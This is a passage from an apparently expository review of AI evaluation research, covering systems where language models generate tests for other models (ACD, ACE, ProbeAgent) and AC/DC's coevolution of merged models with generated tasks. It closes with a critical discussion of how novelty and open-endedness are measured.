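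Average scores are not enough to tell whether training enabled a model to solve new puzzles or only made it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. SPADE raised the 30B-A3B model's score on Reasoning Gym's algorithmic puzzles from 18% to 32.1%. If the untrained model had an 18% chance on every puzzle, it would solve 96% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and the gain could come entirely from greater reliability. If it instead always solved the same 18% and never the rest, the gain would have to include puzzles it could not solve before. Neither paper reports how many puzzles the untrained model could solve in repeated attempts, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

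## Automated Capability Discovery: one model invents tests for another

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It launched in March 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard software, which carries forward only the model's own notes, its best score was 62.7%. Less than six months after launch, the benchmark had almost no room left to measure progress in the first setup.

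A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, and more often in older ones (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

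A language model can keep writing new tests. GenEnv and SPADE generate tasks to train an agent, and *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses generated tasks to select models. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses them to examine a model. Its system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), trains nothing, so it can reveal only skills and weaknesses that the model already has.

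### How ACD writes and scores a test

ACD uses a "scientist" model that writes tests and a "subject" model that takes them. The same model can play both roles. Each test is a task family, written as a short Python program in a simplified version of METR's standard format. The program contains two similar tasks, instructions for the subject, and a function that scores an answer as 1 or 0. In the simplest family, the subject has to repeat "Hello, world!" or "Greetings, universe!" exactly, and the function checks whether the answer matches the requested string. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a story, the function can ask GPT-4o to judge the answer.

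The search starts from an archive of trivial families like this one. Each generation then has four steps.

1. The scientist receives the code of an earlier family that the subject passed, with summaries of some others, and writes a new family.
2. ACD runs the new family on the subject and shows the scientist the result. The scientist has up to five rounds to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
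3. GPT-4o compares the family with the five most similar ones in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new", a criterion that comes from OMNI.
4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning before it answers. It passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

Task families that the subject passes enter the archive as discovered capabilities, and those it fails enter as failure modes. Both can appear in the scientist's later prompts, as in OMNI-EPIC. The prompt includes a warning that an earlier failure may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that the task was faulty.

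Lu and colleagues describe these as tasks that the subject consistently solves or consistently fails, but three successes in five attempts count as a pass. A subject that solves a task half the time is therefore equally likely to pass or fail, and one that solves it 70% of the time would still fail about one time in six.

### GPT-4o tests itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 generations. ACD kept 1,330 families as new, and a clustering program sorted them into 25 groups covering subjects such as logic puzzles, programming, music, contracts and jokes. Adding up the published results for the groups gives an overall pass rate of 89%.

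GPT-4o did worst in advanced mathematics, where it passed 55% of the families, and in one of the puzzle groups, where it passed 70%. It passed every family in the dialogue, legal text, metaphor and recipe groups. Such tasks rarely have a single right answer, so GPT-4o was probably grading its own writing on many of them. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from how strictly ACD could check the answers.

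The run cost $450, or about 9 cents per generation. Lu and colleagues round this to $0.10 per task created, but that figure counts proposals that ACD rejected. Each family it kept cost about 34 cents, still far less than paying people to write tests.

About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. It could also mean that GPT-4o can keep finding new subjects for the same few skills. Writing a riddle about gravity, for example, would test much the same ability as writing one about magnetism. Lu and colleagues claim in one version of the abstract that ACD reveals "thousands of capabilities", but in another they refer to thousands of tasks and dozens of broader capability areas, which fits the evidence better.

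### Changing the subject and the scientist

Lu and colleagues then replaced the subject model first and the scientist model second. The table gives the results of 5,000 generations with each pair. The pass rates are again totals from the published results for each group.

| Scientist | Subject | New families | Groups | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
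| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

Llama3-8B is a much smaller open model from Meta. The researchers first gave it the 1,330 families that GPT-4o had written for itself. Llama did considerably worse than GPT-4o on tasks that required several steps of reasoning, but the gap was narrower in creative writing. The researchers then ran a new search in which GPT-4o could adapt the tests to Llama's results. Llama passed 28% of the families in the main puzzle group and 42% in mathematics. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because the two models took different tests.

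Llama's striking failures included rotating a 3 × 3 grid incorrectly and, in a logic puzzle, repeating the same two deductions until it ran out of space. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already knew about such failures in small models. They still count them as discoveries for GPT-4o, the scientist model, because its training data ended before this version of Llama was released, so a discovery in their sense only has to be new to the scientist model.

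Replacing the scientist had a much larger effect on the topics covered. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the search produced more than twice as many new families, and they were more abstract and interdisciplinary. Nine of the 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired stories. These nine contain 633 families, 22% of the total. No group from GPT-4o's own search has "quantum" in its name.

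GPT-4o judged novelty in both searches, so the difference comes from the scientist model. The larger archive does not show that GPT-4o has more capabilities than its own search found, because a task can differ from the nearest five families in the archive without requiring a new capability. A quantum-inspired story, for example, may require only ordinary storytelling.

In three shorter runs with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, the task families covered a similar range of topics each time, which Lu and colleagues call a stable "capability signature". But the range also stayed similar when Llama became the subject, and it changed when Claude became the scientist. The topics therefore mostly reflect the scientist, and the pass rates are more informative about the subject. The researchers recommend using several scientists, which would widen the coverage but would not reveal what all of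 them had missed.

### Comparing the scores with people's judgements

To check the tests, Lu and colleagues surveyed people with experience of language models on the online platform CloudResearch. Participants saw a task's description, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, meaning that the instructions made sense and fitted the ability the task was supposed to measure. A task that met these criteria but had a wrong answer key would still pass.

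The participants also judged whether GPT-4o had succeeded. Lu and colleagues compared their judgements with ACD's using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × agreed successes / (2 × agreed successes + disagreements)

ACD's automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 leaves out answers that both sides call wrong, so a lenient judge can score well when most answers are right. For example, if people consider 75 of 100 answers correct and a judge passes all 100, they agree on 75 successes and disagree on 25 answers. That judge's F1 score is 150/175, which is also 0.86. ACD's judge did lean towards leniency, wrongly passing more answers than it wrongly failed.

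Agreement was lower on tasks that participants rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the share of answers that ACD passed hardly changed, while the share that participants judged successful fell steeply. ACD may have been too lenient in grading hard tasks, or participants may have doubted correct answers that they could not follow. Participants earned 25 cents per task and an average of $15.79 an hour, which works out to about 57 seconds per task. That is very little time to check an answer that requires specialized knowledge. Experts would need to review the answers to determine whose judgments were right.

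ACD also marked some correct answers wrong. GPT-4o correctly gave the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0 as 1 and −2.5, but the judge rejected them. Lu and colleagues say that fragile processing of the subject's responses can cause such mistakes. ACD scores only the text after the word "Answer", so when a task asks for full working, the judge does not receive any working that the subject puts before that word.

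### A failure that may be a correct answer

Lu and colleagues present one task as evidence that GPT-4o can fail to follow simple instructions in sequence. GPT-4o has to change the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." in three steps. The table shows the text after each step.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the words | dog. lazy the over jumps fox brown quick The |
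| Capitalize the first letter of each word | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |
| Replace "dog" with "cat", matching case | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |
| Replace "dog" with "cat", ignoring case | Cat. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |

GPT-4o's answer is the third line. After the second step, the text contains "Dog" but not "dog", so a case-sensitive replacement has nothing to change. Python's standard replace function is case-sensitive and would give the same answer.

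Most people would probably expect "Cat", so it is reasonable to call the answer unhelpful. But this task doesn't show whether the model forgot the last instruction or followed it literally. Putting the replacement before the capitalization would have removed the ambiguity.

### A success that leaves out part of the object

The paper's example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning has the opposite problem. GPT-4o receives written descriptions of an object from three directions and has to identify the object. It answers that the object is a square pyramid, 4 units wide and 3 units high.

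| View | Described in the task | What GPT-4o's pyramid would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Front | A square base with a triangle on top | A triangle |
| Side | A rectangle with a triangle on top, 5 units high in total | A triangle, 3 units high |
| Top | A square, 4 units wide | A square, 4 units wide |

A pyramid looks like a triangle from the side. A rectangle under the triangle means the pyramid is standing on something, most naturally a box. If the pyramid is 3 units high and the whole object is 5, the box must be 2 units high. GPT-4o repeats that the total height is 5 units but never mentions a box, so its measurements are inconsistent.

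The task is also faulty. Taken literally, the front view shows a square 4 units high under a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7, but the side view is 5 units high. The views agree only if the 4-unit square is the object's footprint. A good answer would have described the box or pointed out the contradiction. GPT-4o did neither, and ACD still counted its answer as a success.

### Choosing the highlights

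Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand after two other methods worked poorly. They first asked survey participants which results were surprising, but the participants picked about 37% of the tasks, too many for a useful filter. They then had the model predict which results people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers considered interesting.

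Nobody recorded a prediction of what GPT-4o would be able to do, so the examples show what surprised three researchers after they had seen the results. The survey participants also gave their opinions only after seeing GPT-4o's answers, and those opinions suggest that even people who use language models have no shared idea of what to expect.

Looking for surprises also tends to select scoring errors. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy tasks and really fails 10 of them, while the scoring wrongly marks 2% of the other 990, or about 20, as failures. Two-thirds of the apparent failures would then be scoring errors, even though the scoring is right 98% of the time. Surprising results therefore need much more careful checking than typical ones.

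Some of the other highlights also have problems. The paper describes a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle that the researchers could not find online. The printed version, however, has 15 clues and is essentially the classic zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

In another example, GPT-4o has to build a cipher from colour words but uses ten animals instead, which the paper presents as a failure to follow instructions. Each task family contains two tasks, and the answer would fit if the other task asked for animals. Two more examples have the same mismatch. A question about the constructed language Lojban has an answer about Ithkuil, a different constructed language, and instructions about a species named the Resonants have an answer about the Chromavores. The most likely explanation is that the paper printed one task's instructions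 with the answer to the other task in its family, in which case the cipher example does not show a failure to follow instructions.

ACD found real mistakes. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Llama calculated a monthly car-loan payment as $382.00 instead of about $377.42. These examples are convincing because anyone can check them without a theory of what language models should be able to do.

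An earlier workshop version, *Beyond Benchmarking* (2024), explored whether models could remove the manual part of evaluation entirely. By 2025, Lu and colleagues recommended using ACD to "augment, not replace" existing tests of safety and capability. ACD can compile its results into a report, but the researchers advise people to review the examples. This is sensible, since an unreviewed report could have listed the pyramid as a strength and the cipher as a weakness.

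### A version for mathematics with newer models

Lu and colleagues suggested that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would make better scientists and interesting subjects. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) comes closest to repeating ACD with such models. Its method, ACE, uses ACD's terms and task format. The scientist, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and wrote 8,529 tasks, about 109 per capability.

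ACE is less open-ended than ACD because it works from a fixed outline instead of building on an archive, but its scores are easier to interpret. A result based on about 100 similar problems is far more reliable than a pass or fail on one small family. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, with different strengths. For example, o3-mini was slightly ahead in geometry, and Claude in linear algebra.

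In ACE, o4-mini also solved each problem to produce a reference answer, then checked that answer in a separate pass. Afkanpour and colleagues reviewed 180 tasks by solving the problems themselves.

| | ACE accepted the task | ACE rejected the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer correct | 158 | 14 |
| Reference answer wrong | 1 | 7 |

The check agreed with the researchers on 91.7% of the tasks. Accepting every task would have agreed with them on 95.6%, because only eight answers were wrong. But the check rejected seven of those eight, and losing 14 good tasks in the process is worthwhile when the scientist can easily write more. The review also found that many tasks for the same capability were too similar, and that some referred to earlier questions that the subject would not see.

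ACE can reduce the number of tests needed by choosing which capability to test next. It places the capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together, and uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the subject's scores on untested capabilities and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. ACE then tests the capability that should most reduce the uncertainty across the map. This works only if the subject's scores are similar on neighbouring capabilities, so a weakness confined to one narrow skill could go unnoticed.

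Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on one model to write, verify and score the tasks, and propose a panel of different models. If the reference answers come from the scientist's own attempts, the scientist also cannot reliably test a subject on problems that the scientist cannot solve. Tasks with answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large Sudoku, are an exception.

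### Testing whether a failure recurs

Several systems look for patterns of failure rather than isolated examples. *ProbeLLM* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on test cases that a model wrote and nobody validated. It searches for failures with verifiable evidence and groups them by type of mistake. *FailureScope* (2026) used 1,203 generated tasks. Of these, 1,098 targeted 15 clusters of weaknesses at graded levels of difficulty, and the other 105 were altered versions that tested how easily a change in the task could make a model fail.

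*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the explanation for each failure. It studies agents that use tools over many steps, for example to edit files or run commands. ProbeAgent takes a benchmark task that the agent has failed and writes new versions of it. Before using a version, it confirms that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.

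When the agent fails one of these tests, a language model proposes a cause. ProbeAgent then writes sibling tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report, a sibling might have it query a database and save the result in another format. If the agent attempts at least three siblings and makes the same mistake in two-thirds or more of them, ProbeAgent treats the mistake as a general habit. If the mistake never recurs, ProbeAgent attributes it to the original task.

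The rule is fairly generous, because a sibling counts if the mistake occurs in any attempt at it. With three siblings and three independent attempts at each, a mistake the agent makes in 30% of attempts would qualify as a habit about 73% of the time, and one it makes in 10% of attempts would qualify about 18% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and agent software, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. They collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and produced 536 descriptions of recurring mistakes. One describes agents that plan a necessary action but never take it. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. However, the descriptions average just over two failures each, so many of the patterns rest on very few examples.

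Sibling tasks would have been a good way to investigate why GPT-4o failed to replace "dog". Some could ask for the replacement before the capitalization, and others could use a word that was already capitalized. If GPT-4o then made every replacement, the capital letter would probably have caused the original failure.

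## Task-capability coevolution: language models and their tests evolved together

Automated Capability Discovery writes tests for a fixed model. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, which researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI presented at ICLR in April 2026, the models change too. The system, AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), keeps a population of language models and a growing archive of tests. Test results determine which models survive and which tests come next. Among systems whose evolving agents are language models, AC/DC is the closest to POET. But POET pairs each walker with one course and trains it there, whereas AC/DC gives every model all the current tests and trains none of them.

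### Breeding models without training

A run starts with three fine-tuned versions of the same base model: a general assistant, a programming specialist and a mathematics specialist. In each of the run's 50 generations, AC/DC breeds eight new models from a population of up to 16.

Every new model has two parents. AC/DC works out how far each parent's weights have moved from the base model, then adds a mixture of the two changes to the base:

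child = base + *a* × (parent 1 − base) + (1 − *a*) × (parent 2 − base)

The mixing proportion, *a*, is random and applies to the whole model. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the mathematics specialist and 0.8 in the programming specialist. With *a* = 0.5, the child's weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

AC/DC then mutates the child. It splits each weight matrix into components and adds random noise to the strengths of the 256 that contribute most. Some merges ruin a model, so a judge model checks the child's answers to three random tasks, and AC/DC discards the child if the answers are gibberish.

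AC/DC takes its merging method from CycleQD, an earlier system described in Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity*. CycleQD also produced a varied population of small models from specialists, but it selected them on fixed benchmarks. AC/DC replaces these benchmarks with tasks that change during the run.

### Writing and filtering the tests

Every five generations, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, writes new tasks in the format that Automated Capability Discovery uses. It receives one existing task to build on and three others for reference. It is prompted to write a harder task, an easier one or a different one, depending on how many of the current models pass the task it is building on.

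A new task then goes through three filters. The first is the novelty check from Automated Capability Discovery, which here compares the task with three similar ones instead of five. Next, Qwen2.5-72B tries to solve the task and corrects any errors this exposes. Finally, if no model in the population can solve the task, AC/DC restores the parent task. Up to 250 tasks are active at a time, and a run accepts about 1,000 in total and rejects about as many.

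Three reviewers considered 97.8% of a sample of these tasks correct. Their instructions were to judge each task's definition, not its implementation, so they could easily have missed faulty scoring. At least two of the ten generated tasks printed in the paper have this problem. In one, agent A puts a ball in a box and tells agent B, and agent C later looks inside. To pass, an answer has to state that A knows that C knows about the ball, although nothing suggests that A saw C look. Another task asks for a function that finds the longest common subsequence of two lists. One of its tests accepts only ABCDE for the inputs ABCDE and EDCBA, but the right answer is a single letter, so a correct program fails.

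### Why a weaker model may survive

AC/DC records each model's passes and failures on the active tasks as a list of ones and zeros, called a skill vector. This list defines the model's niche, so researchers don't have to choose specialties, such as chemistry, in advance.

AC/DC always keeps the model that passes the most tasks. It compares every other model with each model that passes more tasks, and gives the weaker model credit for tasks that only it passes. Tasks that most of the population fails can earn more credit. A model's score is the average credit from the three comparisons where it earns the least, or from all of them if there are fewer than three.

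This invented example has room for two of three models. Each task's weight is the share of models that fail it.

| | Algebra | Coding | Law | Chemistry | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 | Always kept |
| Model B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 0 |
| Model C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 33 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | |

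Model B passes nothing that A fails, so its score is zero. Model C passes chemistry, which A and B both fail. Chemistry has a weight of 2/3 out of a total of 2, which gives C a score of 33%. AC/DC therefore keeps A and C, although B passes twice as many tasks as C. Together A and C pass all four tasks, while A and B would pass only three.

The same rule rewards scoring mistakes. If only one model claims that A knows what C saw in the box, and the scorer wrongly marks this correct, that model gets credit for a rare skill.

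A weak model can also be a useful parent. One model in the final Qwen2 group descends from a model that passed 47.6% of its tasks, a lower rate than either of that model's own parents (52.8% and 48.8%). The weaker model looks like a stepping stone, but no control run shows what would have happened without it.

A run of AC/DC takes roughly 324 GPU hours and produces an archive of about 80 models. AC/DC then picks a group of three or eight models that together pass as many of the archived tasks as possible.

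### Eight tries against one

The researchers measured each group of models by its coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly. They used eight benchmarks of general knowledge, science, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Four of these were multiple-choice, and a group could reach full coverage on them if its models picked every option between them. The researchers therefore removed the options and had a language model grade the answers.

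Across four model families, groups of eight covered an average of 10.2 percentage points more than a much larger model from the same family, but the larger model had only one try at each question. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in eight independent tries.

The paper also includes fairer comparisons. In one, the general assistant answers each question eight times, with some randomness in its output. In another, reported only in an appendix, the three starting models share eight tries. The table shows average coverage in percent.

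| Family | Larger model, one try | General assistant, eight tries | Three starting models, eight tries in total | AC/DC, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 61.3 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 60.4 |

AC/DC's Qwen2.5 group leads the larger model by 9.8 points, but asking the general assistant eight times gives a lead of 9.2. In all three Qwen families, the starting models with eight tries did slightly better than the evolved group, and only the DeepSeek group has a clear advantage. The Qwen3 result may be wrong, because it depends on a score of 95.4% on MBPP, a programming benchmark where the larger model scored 83.8% and AC/DC's group 86.0%. Without MBPP, AC/DC would be half a point ahead in that family.

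This baseline is a good test of whether breeding new models was worth the effort, even though the researchers rightly object that dividing the eight tries among the starting models is arbitrary and that a different split would give different results.

Two other choices make the averages look better. The averages cover four model families but leave out Llama 3, where merging worked badly and AC/DC's group covered 61.4%, compared with 65.5% for the general assistant with eight tries. Including Llama 3 would reduce AC/DC's average lead over that baseline from 2.0 points to 0.8. The Qwen2.5 result also comes from a run that started without one of the four hand-written seed tasks, a programming exercise. Two runs with all four seed tasks averaged below the general assistant on each of the four benchmarks that were originally multiple-choice.

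The test conditions also seem to have lowered the larger models' scores. Answers on those four benchmarks were limited to 256 tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0% on GPQA's science questions. Even with the answer options restored, it scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests badly formatted or unfinished answers more than a lack of knowledge. The search that produced AC/DC's models limited answers to 512 tokens, which favours models that answer briefly.

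The grading may also help AC/DC. By default, Sakana AI's released *AC/DC* code uses Qwen2.5-72B to grade the open-ended benchmark answers. The same model writes AC/DC's tasks and grades many of the answers to them, so the search may favour models whose answers Qwen tends to accept.

Coverage also counts a correct answer even if nobody can tell which of the eight it is, so the researchers tested automatic ways of picking one. On GSM8K, school-level word problems, the Qwen2.5 group's coverage was 96.4%, but the answers picked were right only 89.9% of the time. The larger model got 91.7% right on its own. Averaged over all families and benchmarks, the evolved groups were 0.3 points behind the larger models and 1.1 points ahead of the general assistant with eight tries.

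### Fixed tasks in place of evolving ones

The paper reports that evolving the tasks raised coverage by 3.6 points for a group of eight Qwen2.5 models, from 64.3% with a static task set to 67.9%. For a group of three, the gain was only 0.1 points.

The static result is a snapshot of an ordinary run at generation 5, just before the tasks first changed, rather than a separate run with fixed tasks. By then AC/DC had bred 40 new models, compared with 400 over a full run, so the 3.6 points include the benefit of a search ten times as long. The researchers argue that a run with fixed tasks would have stalled at about this point, because a search on fixed benchmark questions found fewer and fewer new models. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by continuing the run with the same tasks.

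The search on benchmark questions is a better comparison. The researchers evolved Qwen2 models on 200 fixed questions from four benchmarks, using either AC/DC's selection method or CycleQD. On seven benchmarks, groups of eight models covered 66.5% with AC/DC's selection method and 65.4% with CycleQD, compared with 69.0% for the full AC/DC method. However, AC/DC's tasks were also more numerous and more varied. To isolate the effect of coevolution, the researchers would need to write a similar set of 1,000 tasks in advance and run the search on them for 50 generations.

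They also removed other parts of the system, again using Qwen2.

| Version | Coverage by eight models |
|---|---|
| Full AC/DC | 69.0 |
| No novelty filter for tasks | 68.6 |
| No gibberish filter | 68.1 |
| Models selected only by number of passes | 67.8 |
| No mutation | 67.8 |
| All four changes together | 62.0 |

No single change lowered the score by more than 1.2 points, but all four together lowered it by 7.0. Perhaps the population fills up with near-copies when neither mutation nor selection keeps it varied. For groups of three, which need less variety, all four changes together lowered the score by 2.4 points, about as much as the worst single change did for those groups.

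### New skills or recombined ones

The word "novel" in the paper's title could mean that the bred models solve tasks that none of their ancestors could, or only that they combine existing skills in new ways. Both can be true at once. Suppose one model can interpret a contract but makes arithmetic mistakes, and another calculates well but misreads the contract. A child that inherits both skills could work out a penalty payment that neither parent could, without learning any new law or arithmetic.

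Besides sorting the starting models into specialists, the population can produce a model that is better overall. The best Qwen2.5 child passed 63.5% of all the tasks from its run, compared with 56.2% for the best starting model. The child's score is inflated because it was chosen as the best of about 80 models on those same tasks, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. In the DeepSeek run, however, the best child did slightly worse than the best starting model.

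The most direct evidence is a count of tasks that only one side solved. The three best Qwen2 children solved 153 of 1,117 tasks that all three starting models failed, while the starting models solved 23 that all three children failed. With DeepSeek, the children solved 100 tasks that the starting models failed, and the starting models solved 149 that the children failed. Each model had one try at each task, so a starting model might have solved many of the 153 with more attempts.

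The paper prints four tasks that a Qwen2.5 child passed and the starting models failed. One is a probability question, which the child answers correctly and with sound reasoning. Another is to prove Bertrand's postulate, that there is always a prime number between *n* and 2*n* when *n* is greater than 1. The child constructs a number that no prime up to *n* divides, and concludes that it must have a prime factor between *n* and 2*n*. This doesn't follow, because the number's prime factors can all be larger than 2*n*. For *n* = 5, one such number is 2 × 5! − 1 = 239, which is itself prime. AC/DC's judge accepted the proof, and the researchers also call it correct. A third task is about whether penguins have wings, and the child's explanation includes both the claim that they do and the claim that they don't.

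Some of the improvement may come from repairing defects in the starting models. On the Bertrand task, two of the three starting models answered with random symbols. The DeepSeek results also suggest that merging combined skills the models already had. The table shows coverage of two mathematics benchmarks with three tries per question.

| | Minerva MATH (harder problems) | GSM8K (school-level problems) |
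|---|---|---|
| General assistant, three tries | 22.9 | 74.2 |
| Three starting models, one try each | 49.5 | 55.0 |
| AC/DC, three models | 49.5 | 84.0 |

The starting models did much better than the general assistant on the harder problems, presumably because of the mathematics specialist, but they covered little more than half of the school-level ones. Those were almost certainly not too hard for the specialist, so it may have had trouble with the prompt or the answer format. AC/DC's models stayed strong on the harder problems and did far better on the school-level ones, as we would expect if they combined the specialist's mathematics with the assistant's ability to follow instructions.

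The researchers largely accept this interpretation, writing that AC/DC finds skills mainly through merging, not by acquiring knowledge, and that its results are "bounded by the initial seed models' capabilities". Only mutation can take a model beyond mixtures of the starting weights, and removing it lowered performance by just 1.2 points. In one run, the generator's requests for harder tasks had dropped sharply by generation 45, which the researchers take as a sign that the population had reached its limits.

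## How novelty and open-ended progress are measured

AC/DC seemed to be running out of new tasks by the end of one run, but papers more often report that a system was still producing them when its run stopped, as with OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery. The meaning of such results depends on how the researchers decided that a task was new.

### Novel and learnable for a particular observer

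Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness for any system that produces things in sequence, such as tasks or trained agents. The system is open-ended for a given observer if its products stay both novel and learnable. The observer studies the products in order and tries to predict later ones. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the expected error when an observer who has seen the first *t* products predicts product *T*, the two conditions are

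novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, some later product *T*′ has ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*)

learnability: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*)

In other words, something harder to predict always lies ahead, and studying more of the history always helps. These invented errors fit both conditions.

| Observer has seen | Error on task 10 | Error on task 20 | Error on task 30 |
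|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 tasks | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 tasks | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors grow along each row (novelty) and shrink down each column (learnability). A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the odds for each pixel, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because the old channels don't help to predict the next one.

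The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and a superintelligent alien could understand them but would not be surprised by them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable.

How long a system is observed matters as much. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before it began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended with a time horizon of one month. Likewise, a run of only 15,000 iterations would not have revealed the original POET's plateau.

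By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can learn to model that dataset. It is like the static, but with a much richer pattern. Hughes and colleagues allow that changing what is in the prompt could get around this limit, and an archive of earlier tasks changes the prompt in this way.

Measuring an observer's prediction errors is laborious, so researchers mostly use easier substitutes based on how agents behave, where tasks fall in a text embedding space, or a language model's judgment.

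### Agents that rank differently

Enhanced POET's PATA-EC measure counts a course as new if it changes how the walkers rank, and ANNECS also depends on the walkers' scores. Renaming a course's obstacles would not change either measure, because it would not change how well the walkers perform.

Luck can distort them. Suppose five agents are equally good at a card game, so that chance decides their order in any batch of games. PATA-EC would typically put two batches of the same game about 1.1 apart, close to the 1.27 between the flat course and the stumps in the earlier example, where the maximum was 1.58. Playing more games would not help, because it would shrink the gaps between the scores, and PATA-EC uses only the ranks. Treating scores as tied unless they clearly differ would solve this particular problem.

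The measure also cannot distinguish a course that requires a skill no agent has yet learned from one that is impossible. Every agent fails both courses, so all the agents tie.

### Maps of text

OMNI-EPIC measures variety by cell coverage, the number of occupied cells on a map of the tasks' embeddings. A generator can score well by changing the story of a task while keeping the underlying problem the same.

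| Setting | Problem |
|---|---|
| Farm | 35 chickens and rabbits have 94 legs. How many are rabbits? |
| Car park | 35 motorcycles and cars have 94 wheels. How many are cars? |
| Quiz | 35 questions, worth 2 or 4 points each, add up to 94 points. How many are worth 4? |

Every version has the same answer, 12, and the same method of solution. Versions set in space stations and medieval courts could still fill much of the map. Momennejad and Raileanu would not count this as progress, because in their framework new tasks matter when they require new basic operations or new ways of combining them.

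Coverage is also a weak measure of breadth in short runs. OMNI-EPIC's map has 2,500 cells. If 200 tasks were placed at random across the whole map, they would fill about 192 cells, compared with about 171 if they were all placed at random within one quarter of it.

A training system that penalizes similar wording can still produce reworded duplicates, as happened in R-Zero. In this system, one language model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. The question-writing model loses reward for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty shrank during training, suggesting that the questions were becoming more varied. They then had a model translate each question into a short program, with names such as "apples" replaced by variables, and compared the programs. By that measure, repetition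 was rising both within and between rounds. GPT-4o compared new questions with their three nearest predecessors and judged 71% of the new questions to be duplicates early on and 84% later.

Even genuine variety does not always lead to progress. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which language models propose the new solutions. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict the quality of its final solution. The rate at which it beat its previous best did, but this is not very surprising, since a search that improves more often will usually end with a better solution.

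### A language model's verdict

A capable language model should be able to recognise that the farm and the car park pose the same puzzle if it is given both. But an archive soon becomes too large for one prompt, so OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery give their judges only the few most similar tasks. If the tasks most similar to the car-park puzzle are all about vehicles, the judge won't be given the farm puzzle and could reasonably call the new one original.

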